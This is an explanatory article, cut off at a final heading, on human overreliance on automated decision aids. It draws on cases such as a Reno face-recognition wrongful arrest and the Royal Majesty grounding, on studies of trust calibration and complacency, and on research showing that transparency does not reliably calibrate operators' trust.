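# Overreliance on automated decision aids, and why transparency does not reliably calibrate trust

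## What it means to trust a decision aid as much as it deserves

A decision aid is a system that gives a person advice, an alert or a prediction but leaves the final decision to them. Examples include cockpit warning systems and programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays or pick out card payments that look like fraud. The person using the aid, whom engineers call the operator, can accept or reject its advice. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how operators make that choice, and much of their work concerns overreliance, or accepting wrong advice. A common remedy is transparency, which means telling operators what an aid is for, how it works, why it gave a particular piece of advice and what its limits are. This remedy is based on the assumption that operators who understand an aid will trust it about as much as they should.

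An arrest in Nevada shows the mistake in an ordinary setting. On 17 September 2023, a face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. The software rated the match at 100 percent. Killinger was carrying a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a name different from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the police officer at the casino phoned his sergeant about the contradiction, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. The officer replied that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes the body-camera recording, in which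 the officer reasons that the software and the photographs would lead any prudent person to see one man with two identities. Fingerprints taken after the arrest cleared Killinger.

The officer had other evidence in his hand, but he explained it away to fit the match. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. He also had the aid's score, which was misleading. Face recognition yields probabilities, so no algorithm can match anyone with 100 percent certainty, as Biometric Update points out. Killinger's amended complaint states that the officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none. A federal judge found the officer immune from suit over the arrest itself but let Killinger add the city as a defendant. Burt (2026) reported in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition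 arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that by October 2026 the city's liability depended on how it trained its police.

Training and written rules may not be enough. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a similar suit in Kentucky, where a detective is accused of relying on a face match alone. According to the complaint, the detective's department had a policy that treated such matches as leads and never as proof of identity. If the allegation is right, the written policy did not prevent the arrest.

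### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The officer in Reno may have trusted the software too much, but trust is a state of mind, separate from an act such as the arrest. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary many later researchers adopted, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, either acting on the aid's advice or leaving a task to it.

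Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a framework from social psychology, due to Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver who believes that a navigation system has current maps comes to trust it, intends to follow it, and then does. But a driver who intends to follow it may have no time to enter the address, or may find that entering it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the driver's confidence in their own sense of direction also affect whether they use the system, so trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

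Not everyone separates trust from reliance in this way. The most cited definition when Lee and See were writing, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some writers treat trust as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See object that these definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of other factors, such as workload and self-confidence. Another reason to keep trust separate from reliance is that we can then ask whether operators whose trust is better founded make better choices, which turns out to be an important question.

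People can rely on a decision aid more than they say they should. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator experiment in which pilots learned beforehand that they had five other indicators of engine fire besides the cockpit's alert message. When the alerting system displayed a false fire message during the flight, virtually all of them shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

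Skitka measured a similar gap in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Undergraduates performed simulated flight tasks, and half of them had an aid that told them when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. On average they underrated the aid, guessing that its directives were correct about 82 percent of the time when the actual figure was 94 percent. Yet of the six directives that contradicted the gauges or the map, they followed an average of 3.92, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Skitka calls following such a directive a commission error, as opposed to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

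Students who guessed that the aid erred more often did make fewer commission errors. (Skitka's discussion states the opposite, but the table shows a negative correlation between commission errors and the estimated share of wrong directives.) Strictly speaking, an estimate of accuracy is a belief that comes before trust, and students working for course credit had little to lose. Still, too much trust alone does not easily explain why people who underrated the aid obeyed it against instruments they knew to be accurate.

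The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. In the older literature, following Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, "misuse" means relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" means rejecting its capabilities. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case.

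### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust in an aid and the aid's capabilities. Lee and See illustrate it with a diagram that has the aid's capability, which they also label trustworthiness, on the horizontal axis and the operator's trust on the vertical axis. An operator is well calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the aid can do and may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, where trust falls short and may lead to disuse.

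The diagram is schematic. If capability is measured as a success rate and trust as a rating on a seven-point questionnaire, a 6 out of 7 can't be compared with 80 percent until somebody decides how to convert one into the other. It is easier to see whether one person's trust rises and falls with capability. Lee and See call this resolution, meaning how precisely a judgement of trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust.

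A hypothetical face-matching aid is right 95 percent of the time with sharp frontal photographs and 65 percent of the time with dim images from a ceiling camera. Half the pictures are of each kind, so it is right 80 percent of the time overall. An operator who expects 80 percent accuracy on every picture has perfect calibration on average but no resolution. On the diagram, this operator's trust is a flat line that crosses the diagonal at 80. The operator trusts the aid too little with the sharp photographs and too much with the dim images, and the two errors cancel in the average.

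Lee and See say trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes, and low functional specificity when it reflects the system as a whole. The face-matching aid might be good at pulling twenty candidates out of a database but poor at confirming that one of them is the man at the door, and an operator who has seen it search well may also trust it to confirm a match. Temporal specificity describes how closely trust follows changes over time and in circumstances. If somebody knocks the camera out of focus at noon, trust with high temporal specificity drops at noon, while trust with low temporal specificity changes only after the aid has been worse for a long while. Lee and See claim only that good calibration, high resolution and high specificity can mitigate misuse and disuse.

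### An aid that is right 80 times in 100

Averages hide a good deal, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose an aid gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The operator knows this and expects the aid to be right 80 percent of the time. Accordingly they accept 80 pieces of advice and reject 20, but they have no idea which are which and choose at random. On average the result is this:

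| | Right advice (80) | Wrong advice (20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator accepts (80) | 64 | 16 |
| Operator rejects (20) | 16 | 4 |

If an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and an operator accepts its advice in 80, the operator's average trust matches the aid's accuracy exactly. Yet the operator may accept 80 percent of the right advice (64 of 80) and 80 percent of the wrong advice (16 of 20), and so be unable to tell good advice from bad. An operator with perfect judgement would accept the 80 right pieces and reject the 20 wrong ones. Both operators accept 80 pieces of advice and could report the same level of trust, but the first responds appropriately in 68 cases and the second in all 100. Researchers have built formal measures of reliance to distinguish between such operators.

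The first operator would even do better by not thinking about it. Accepting everything gives 80 appropriate responses, against 68. In general, if an aid is right with probability *p* and the operator accepts a share *a* of its advice at random, the expected share of appropriate responses is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

With *p* at 0.8 this comes to 0.2 + 0.6*a*, which keeps rising until *a* reaches 1. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an operator who can't tell good advice from bad does better to accept everything than to match the acceptance rate to the aid's accuracy. Often one mistake is worse than the other. If accepting a wrong face match is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one (and a wrongful arrest for trespass may well be), the same operator should reject everything this aid produces. Accepting some advice and rejecting the rest at random doesn't help in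 either case.

General caution does not solve the problem either. Suppose a warning makes the operator warier, so that they accept 60 pieces of advice instead of 80, still at random. They now accept 12 wrong pieces instead of 16, and an experimenter who counts only those will record less overreliance. But they also reject 32 right pieces instead of 16, so they make 12 more errors in total.

### The transparency assumption

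The hope is that information about the aid will calibrate trust where general caution cannot. Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into three kinds: performance (what the aid does and has done), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). They list predictability under performance, next to reliability, but an aid can be predictable without being reliable. An alarm that goes off at every payment above $1,000 is perfectly predictable, and it may be wrong nearly every time. Predictability helps an operator who has learned where the aid goes wrong, but it can also lead to complacency, which means checking an automated system less than one should.

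People draw inferences among these kinds of information, for instance from how an aid works to how well it will perform. Lee and See reason that if such inferences support trust, a design that makes them easier would promote a more appropriate level of trust. This is close to the transparency assumption. But in the same review, they write that an operator will tend to trust automation whose algorithms are understandable and "seem capable" of doing the job. A design could therefore raise trust by making an aid seem capable, but that trust is appropriate only if the aid is capable in the situation at hand.

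Spelled out, the transparency assumption is a chain of four links:

1. The information about the aid is accurate.
2. The operator takes it in.
3. The operator's trust moves toward the aid's real capability, down as well as up.
4. The operator's reliance follows that trust in the individual case, so that they accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

Any one link can fail while the others hold. A stated reason may have little to do with how the aid produced its output, or a score may imply more certainty than the method supports, as in Reno. A hurried operator may skip accurate information or misunderstand it. An operator who understands it may trust the aid more simply because it gives reasons, even when those reasons should lower their trust. And an operator whose trust is well founded may still fail to act on it, because they are short of time or reluctant to overrule a machine in front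 of a supervisor.

The last link can also fail because the operator lacks the right kind of information. An operator can use an accurate overall figure, such as 80 percent correct, to decide how much to trust the aid in general, but not to pick out the 20 wrong pieces of advice in every 100. That takes information that distinguishes them from the other 80, such as a note that the photograph was too dark or a stated reason that the operator can check and find to be false. Without it, the operator needs either their own knowledge or outside evidence, such as a driving licence with a different name on it, and the willingness to believe that evidence over the aid.

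## Operator studies of the 1980s and 1990s: why predictable automation was watched less

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of supervising an automatic system. The operator has to monitor whether the system is working correctly and, if it isn't, take over or call someone with more experience. Taking over requires manual skill, and deciding whether to shut the plant down requires understanding the fault. How closely operators watch depends partly on how much they trust the machine. From the late 1980s, several psychologists set out to measure what raises and lowers that trust.

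Many operator experiments of the 1980s and 1990s used automatic controllers, which act unless the operator steps in, and others used decision aids. In both cases, the operator has to decide how often to check the machine's output against other evidence.

### From trust between people to trust in machines

Bonnie Muir took her account of trust in machines from research on couples. In 1985 the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed that trust between partners grows in stages. A person first learns to predict what the partner will do, then comes to see the partner as dependable by character, and finally has faith that the partner will go on caring in circumstances neither has met yet. Muir applied all three terms to machines in *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids* (1987). Jieun Lee explains Muir's use of them in *A Study on Human Trust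 in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Predictability is how consistent a machine's actions seem to the operator in a given situation. Dependability is how far the operator can count on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will also cope with situations where nobody has yet seen it work.

Muir expected trust in a machine to depend first on its predictability, then on its dependability, and finally on faith. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested this with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators had to pump raw milk from a vat through a heater at the right rate, since milk that stayed too cool went back to the vat and milk that got too hot was wasted. They could set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and then they rated the pump. The ratings showed the reverse of Muir's order, with overall trust most closely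 following the operators' faith in the pump at first, then its dependability, and finally its predictability. Lee and See connect the early faith with a written description of the automation's purpose, which gave the operators a high level of trust from the start.

This order has not replicated well. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant in new software and tested twelve male students on it, and dependability predicted their overall trust best throughout. A later version with engineering students gave much the same result, except that faith predicted trust best when the students understood how all the subsystems worked. Lee suggests that feeling they understand a mechanism may lead people to base their trust mainly on faith. This was one small experiment, but if Lee is right, telling operators how a machine works could lead them to expect more of it than they have seen it do.

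In the same plant, Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even an error with no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to separate components. Operators used the automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. In 1992 Lee and Moray added operators' confidence in their own manual control as a factor. An operator with modest trust in the pump controller may still leave it running because they expect to do worse themselves.

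### A large steady error and a small random one

Muir and Moray found that a small unpredictable fault in a pump reduced trust more than a large constant one. In Jieun Lee's version of the experiment, the constant fault made the pump run 10 percent above the requested rate. The variable fault produced random errors that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent, so they averaged about 1.6 percent in size, roughly a sixth of the constant error.

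Yet the steady pump is easier to correct. An operator who wants a flow of 100 units can ask for 91 and get 100. This doesn't work with the random pump, because its next error may be high or low. Although the steady pump is less accurate, operators can correct for its predictable error once they notice it and work out its size. An operator who never compares the pump's flow with the level in the vat will keep getting 10 percent too much milk.

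The same is true of advice, provided that the operator knows in which cases the aid goes wrong.

The evidence for this finding about trust is weaker than the reasoning behind it, however. Three of Lee's twelve students let the plant crash, and among the remaining nine, the type of fault in the pump's control had no significant effect on overall trust. Trust ratings averaged about 80 out of 100 for the accurate pump, 76 for the steady fault and 80 for the random one, so if anything the steady fault reduced trust more. The students also pasteurised less of the milk with the steady fault, about 91 percent compared with 95 percent with the random one.

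Lee also put errors into the pump's display, and there the ratings did follow the order that Muir and Moray's result suggests. They averaged 83 for an accurate display, 79 for one that always read 10 percent too high and 75 for one that was wrong at random. Only the difference between the accurate and the random display was statistically significant. An erratic reading may be easier to notice than an erratic pump. A study of nine students can't overturn Muir and Moray's result, but it would be unwise to treat that result as a law.

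The way trust recovers offers some support for this. In Lee and Moray's experiment, as Jieun Lee recounts it, trust fell sharply when a fault appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued. The operators had presumably learned what the fault did and how to work around it.

### Steady reliability and missed failures

If operators trust a predictable machine more, they may watch it less. Muir and Moray found that operators who trusted the automation more monitored it less. This correlation could also arise because operators who rarely check the automation see few reasons to distrust it.

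In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied the automation and counted how many of its failures people caught. Across two experiments, 40 people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main condition, they kept a moving target centred by hand, managed the fuel by hand and supervised an automated routine that detected malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, all at the same time. When the routine missed a malfunction, they had to catch it themselves.

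The automated routine consistently caught about 88 percent of malfunctions for some participants and just over half for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose routine kept switching detected 82 percent of its failures, while those whose routine stayed at one level detected 33 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected nearly all the failures whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

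Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had induced complacency. The number of failures does not explain the gap, because the routine that switched between the two reliability levels spent equal time at each, so its average reliability was halfway between those of the two constant routines.

Constant reliability makes automation only weakly predictable. The participants could learn roughly how often the routine missed malfunctions, but not which one it would miss next. Knowing the failure rate therefore did not help them decide when to check, whereas an operator can correct for the pump's steady 10 percent error. A steady failure rate may still make the automation feel familiar enough to leave unmonitored.

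Automation that misses one malfunction in eight, let alone nearly half, is also far less reliable than anything an airline would install. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested people with automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Among participants with several tasks, about half noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes, and fewer did when it came in the last ten.

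### Omission and commission

In these experiments, people failed to notice problems that the automation had not detected. A decision aid can also give wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both kinds of failure in the flight-simulation experiment described in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) and in Skitka's NASA report. Students in the experiment followed directives that the gauges or the map contradicted.

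On six other occasions, the aid failed to announce an event that required a response. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 percent of these events, compared with 59 percent for students with the aid. Students with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its wrong directives.

The omission result is striking because the students with an aid had the same gauges as those without one. Students without an aid had to keep scanning the gauges, since nothing else would tell them about an event, while most students with one seem to have relied on its prompts to know when to look. The commission result is harder to explain as a failure to look, since the aid drew attention to the gauge or point on the map that showed it was wrong. But a student who obeyed a directive at once, without reading the gauge, would make the same error.

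Both kinds of error seem to have occurred on the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship that ran aground after its navigation system failed without the crew noticing. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Less than an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from speed and heading with no correction for wind or current. It signalled the change with a brief chirp and a few small letters on its display. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and the ship slowly drifted about 17 miles off course. Lee and See say the drift lasted 24 hours, but the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 accident report puts the loss of signal about 34 hours before the grounding.

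During that time the officers plotted the ship's position every hour, using the faulty receiver. The ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, and comparing the two would have exposed the error. As the ship approached the coast, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and mistook it for the buoy that marked the shipping lane. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS position showed the ship on its track. The ship ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, and the Board put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

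The crew checked the ship's position repeatedly, but the checks could not reveal an error in the receiver's position because the plotted position and the autopilot's position both came from it. By the end, they were interpreting the buoys to fit that position, much as the officer in Reno explained away a driving licence that contradicted a face match.

### How unseen failures keep trust high

These results suggest a feedback loop. While the automation works well, each check finds nothing wrong and feels like wasted effort, so an operator with other work to do checks less often. When the automation does fail, the operator is then more likely to be looking elsewhere. If the failure has no immediate consequence (on the open sea, a ship a mile off course looks just like a ship on course), the operator counts that stretch as another success and continues to trust the automation and rarely check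 it.

Suppose an aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 10 of them are wrong. An operator who checks one piece in twenty, at random, has about a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of finding none of the errors. An operator who finds none and counts unchecked advice as correct will overestimate the aid's reliability, believing that it was right all 1,000 times. A more careful operator would conclude only that the aid was right in the 50 or so cases they checked, which are too few to rule out an error rate of 1 percent.

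When operators trust automation, they watch it less and miss failures that would have lowered their trust. A failure they cannot overlook breaks this loop. Muir and Moray's operators lost trust at any sign of incompetence in the automation, and the ten-minute periods of poor performance in Parasuraman's experiment probably had the same effect by periodically showing people that the automation needed watching. On this account, the dangerous failures are those that operators can easily miss.

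People who are generally inclined to trust automation do not always miss more of its failures, as they would if more trust always meant less checking. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, also from 1993, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 percent of failures under constant reliability, compared with 18.7 percent for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more research. The loop describes how one person's checking changes with experience of one machine, so it does not predict which people will be careless.

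*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central role. In its model, an operator's attitudes and the automation's record of reliability together create a potential for complacency. Whether that potential has any effect depends on the situation, above all on how many other tasks compete for attention. A busy operator shifts attention from the raw evidence to the other tasks. If the automation is working, this does no harm, and the uneventful outcome strengthens the habit. If it fails, the operator may miss the failure or follow wrong advice, and an operator who discovers the error will then watch more closely for a time. Since failures are rare in good automation, uneventful use shapes the operator's habits more than failures do.

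The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

In this model, attention includes taking in information as well as looking at it. In experiments on fault diagnosis, researchers recorded which readings operators called up before they accepted an aid's diagnosis. Operators who followed a wrong diagnosis had generally checked less than those who caught the error. But up to half of those who followed it had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They may not have taken the readings in, or may have given them too little weight, so urging them to check more would achieve little.

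### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray, Muir's co-author, objected to the word "complacency". In *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), he argued that missing a failure does not prove that an operator was careless. Checking one instrument takes time from others, so an operator with several things to watch should look only rarely at one that seldom fails. Even an operator who divides their attention optimally, which Moray called "eutactic" behaviour, will therefore miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and show that the operator checked less often.

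A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose each check costs *c*, failures arrive at a rate of λ per minute, and an unnoticed failure costs *L* for every minute that it lasts. An operator who checks every *T* minutes leaves a failure unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is roughly

*c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2.

This is lowest when *T* equals the square root of 2*c*/(λ*L*). If failures become a hundred times rarer, the operator should check a tenth as often. With a decision aid the rule is simpler still: a check that reliably exposes errors is worth making when the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the cost of accepting wrong advice, exceeds the cost of the check. For an aid that is right 94 percent of the time, this means that accepting wrong advice must cost about 17 times as much as a check. (Reading an explanation is one way of checking advice,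 and it has a cost too.)

Moray's argument explains a good deal. It predicts that people will catch nearly everything when monitoring is their only task, because checking then takes almost no attention away from other work. It also makes the single-failure experiment hard to interpret, because someone who has seen an automated routine work without a fault for 20 minutes, with two other tasks to do and nothing at stake, has little reason to keep looking at it.

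The 1993 experiment is harder to reconcile with Moray's argument. The less reliable of the steady routines missed nearly half of all malfunctions, about four times as many as the better one, so by the formula its users should have checked about twice as often. Users of the switching routine should have fallen in between, on average, because the other tasks were the same for everyone. Instead they detected far more failures than the users of the steady routines taken together. A defender of Moray could reply that checking is worth more when reliability changes, since the operator also learns from each look whether the routine has got worse. That may explain part of the gap. But Parasuraman and colleagues counted detected failures rather than looks, so Moray is right that their result cannot show how far anyone's checking fell short of the optimum.

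The effort of checking does not excuse the operators who called up all the readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, because they had already made that effort. It is also a weak excuse for the officers of the Royal Majesty. If comparing the two receivers took ten dollars' worth of an officer's time, and a grounding would cost $7 million, the comparison was worth making even if it had only a 1-in-700,000 chance of preventing one.

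Moray's argument is about where to check as well as how often. If an aid gives 100 pieces of advice, 20 of them wrong, and an operator has time to check 20, random checks will catch four errors on average. But if 16 of the errors fall among 20 dim photographs, an operator who knows that dim photographs cause trouble can catch all 16 by checking those 20.

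## Telling operators how an aid works and why it errs, from 2003

Knowing why an aid errs can help an operator choose what to check, such as dim photographs if those cause trouble. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid helped them. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

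### Too much reliance and too little in the same task

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier experiments with slides of the same terrain. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, and about half of the 200 or so slides contained a soldier. The researchers told the students that the aid, a computer routine, scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being.

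In one experiment, the students saw the aid's answer before they gave their own. They knew the aid was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on their group. They had an estimated 27 percent chance of error when the aid was wrong and 13 percent when it was right. Overreliance outweighed under-reliance at all three levels of reliability. The students would have made some of the errors in both cases without any aid.

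In other experiments, students answered first and saw the aid's answer afterwards. At the end they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81 percent chose their own answers. The mistake cost them little, since a student who was right 80 percent of the time, with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time, gave up 50 cents on average. In one of the experiments, 23 percent of the students explained their choice by saying they trusted the aid less than themselves, so distrust accounts for only part of the result.

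Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since advice that arrives first can replace a person's own search. But the experiments also differed in what they measured. One measured answers slide by slide, and the others measured a single choice between two complete sets of answers.

In *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015) summarise a result from the 2003 studies in which students stopped under-relying on the aid when they received continuous feedback on its performance compared with their own, even though they did not see its individual decisions. This feedback is performance information, in Lee and See's terms, and it gave the students a reason to trust the better aid without explaining how it worked.

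### How an explanation excuses an error

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that an aid's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did. In the study, 75 people performed 40 trials of a memory test in which they picked out an image they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation and then made a final choice.

It can be rational for a failure to change an operator's trust more than a success does. An operator who has seen an aid get nine cases out of ten right might estimate its accuracy at 90 percent. Another success raises the estimate to 10 out of 11, or 91 percent, while a failure lowers it to 9 out of 11, or 82 percent. The failure changes the estimate nine times as much because it was more surprising. The students at Cameron University went further and came to distrust aids that were still reliable.

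Explaining an error can limit the damage to trust, because an unexplained error might happen again on any slide. If the operator learns that the aid's contrast-detecting routine can mistake a person-shaped shadow for a person, the error seems confined to slides with such shadows, and the operator has less reason to doubt the aid on the others. This inference is sound if shadows cause most of the errors. To benefit from it, the operator must also recognise the shadows in time, which is hard when a slide disappears in under a second.

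Explaining why an aid errs does not reduce its errors, and may only make the operator worry less about them. Suppose an aid is wrong on 40 slides in 100 and an operator working alone would be wrong on 30. Someone explains that shadows cause the aid's errors, and the operator's trust recovers so far that they follow the aid on every slide. They now make 40 errors instead of 30. The explanation was accurate and the operator understood it, but it moved their trust away from the aid's real capability. An explanation may also give the impression that the designers have the aid's faults under control, which would raise trust further.

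*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a similar rise in trust. Its participants used a system for recognising military targets, and the experimenters told some of them its false-alarm rate. Those who knew the rate trusted the system more, and their trust was about the same whether the rate was high or low. The system's overall reliability was the same in both cases, so equal trust was not a mistake in itself. But a high false-alarm rate is a reason to doubt its alarms in particular, which a general rise in trust does not reflect.

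People can adjust to the kind of error an aid makes. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) describes a 2006 study by Sanchez of automation that made only one kind of error, either false alarms or misses. When it made only false alarms, people almost always left things alone while it was silent and almost never acted on its alarms. When it made only misses, they did the reverse. Nobody had told them which kind of error to expect, so they learned which outputs to doubt by using the system.

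Mayer and colleagues also report work by Wilkison, Fisk and Rogers in which it was crucial for operators to know how an automated system worked if they were to rely on it well. Operators with too little explanation or training were likely to make more critical errors. Yet in Mayer and colleagues' own studies, subtle differences in how a system was described changed what people expected of it and how much they depended on it. The effect persisted through some failures and successes by the system, then apparently disappeared with experience. A description can therefore do the most good or harm when an operator is new to an aid.

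### What Lee and See asked designers to show

Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They recommended that displays show the automation's past performance and reveal its process through intermediate results that operators can understand. They also advised simplifying the algorithms where this makes them easier to follow. In their view, operators should know the automation's purpose and the range of situations it was designed for, and training should cover its likely reliability, what governs its behaviour and what it is for.

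Muir had made some of the same recommendations earlier. As Abbass and colleagues summarise them, she wanted operators to have training in how automation works, explicit data on its competence and plenty of chances to try it out.

Lee and See warned about automation that resembles a person, such as by conversing with the user. They advised designers to evaluate such features carefully, because people respond to technology socially and may trust it for reasons unrelated to its capability. They cited research on the tone of software's advice, which found that "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal to dominant users and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. The tone can make advice more acceptable without making it more likely to be right.

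Intermediate results are the most promising item on Lee and See's list because an operator can learn something about the current case from them, while a record of past performance shows only how likely the aid is to be right. But intermediate results help only if the operator has something to compare them with.

### Levels of transparency for uncrewed vehicles

Military researchers have put much of this advice into practice in displays for people who direct uncrewed vehicles, such as drones and robotic boats. Many of these displays use a model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It sorts the information on a display into three levels. Level 1 covers the automation's goals and intentions, level 2 adds the reasons for its advice, and level 3 adds the projected results of following it. An aid might recommend sending a boat instead of an aircraft and state that saving fuel is the top priority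 (level 1), show that a headwind would make the aircraft burn more fuel (level 2), and estimate the boat's arrival time and fuel use (level 3).

There is substantial evidence that transparency improves performance. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), which found that more transparency raised trust (an effect size of 0.81) and reduced errors (−0.99). A literature review by Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) found that transparency improved performance overall. Some of the experiments they reviewed found no gain in accuracy, but none found a statistically significant loss. Studies of experts doing more realistic tasks, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally had favourable results too.

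Sargent and colleagues also separated routine work from cases in which the automation failed. Transparency reduced errors in both, but by less than half as much when the automation failed (−0.44, compared with −1.02). It also increased people's dependence on the automation, more so during failures (0.92) than during routine work (0.22). It is odd that errors fell while people depended more on failing automation, but the studies may have measured dependence in different ways. The average benefit of transparency may still overstate its benefit in the cases where operators most need help.

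*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment on uncrewed vehicles that counted right and wrong advice separately. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission to choose the better of two vehicles by travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The importance of these qualities varied from mission to mission. Map symbols marked conditions such as rain, some of which lay in a vehicle's path and changed its figures. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. After each mission, participants learned whether they and the aid had each been right.

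For half of the missions, the display showed little more than how much weight the aid gave each quality. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated higher on each quality, which conditions the aid had taken into account, and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

With the fuller display, participants accepted correct advice more often but were no more likely to reject wrong advice. They also decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the aid more.

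In an invented example of this pattern, an aid gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. With the plain display, an operator accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With the fuller display, the operator accepts 66 of the right ones and still 10 of the wrong ones. Appropriate responses (accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice) rise from 75 to 81, but overreliance does not change.

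The gain was more than a greater willingness to say yes. If participants had only become more agreeable, they would have accepted more of the wrong advice as well. Researchers who study detection describe this with two measures computed from the share of right advice a person accepts (*H*) and the share of wrong advice they accept (*F*):

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

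Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong. Bias is measured by *c*, and negative values mean a tendency to agree. If *H* goes up and *F* stays the same, sensitivity improves and the bias towards agreeing grows. Both happened in the experiment. Transparency can therefore improve sensitivity without helping operators catch more of the aid's errors.

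Other experiments with uncrewed vehicles have found a similar bias towards agreeing with the aid's advice. In one of them, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) also found that people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling it from the right advice.

### Stating how confident the aid is

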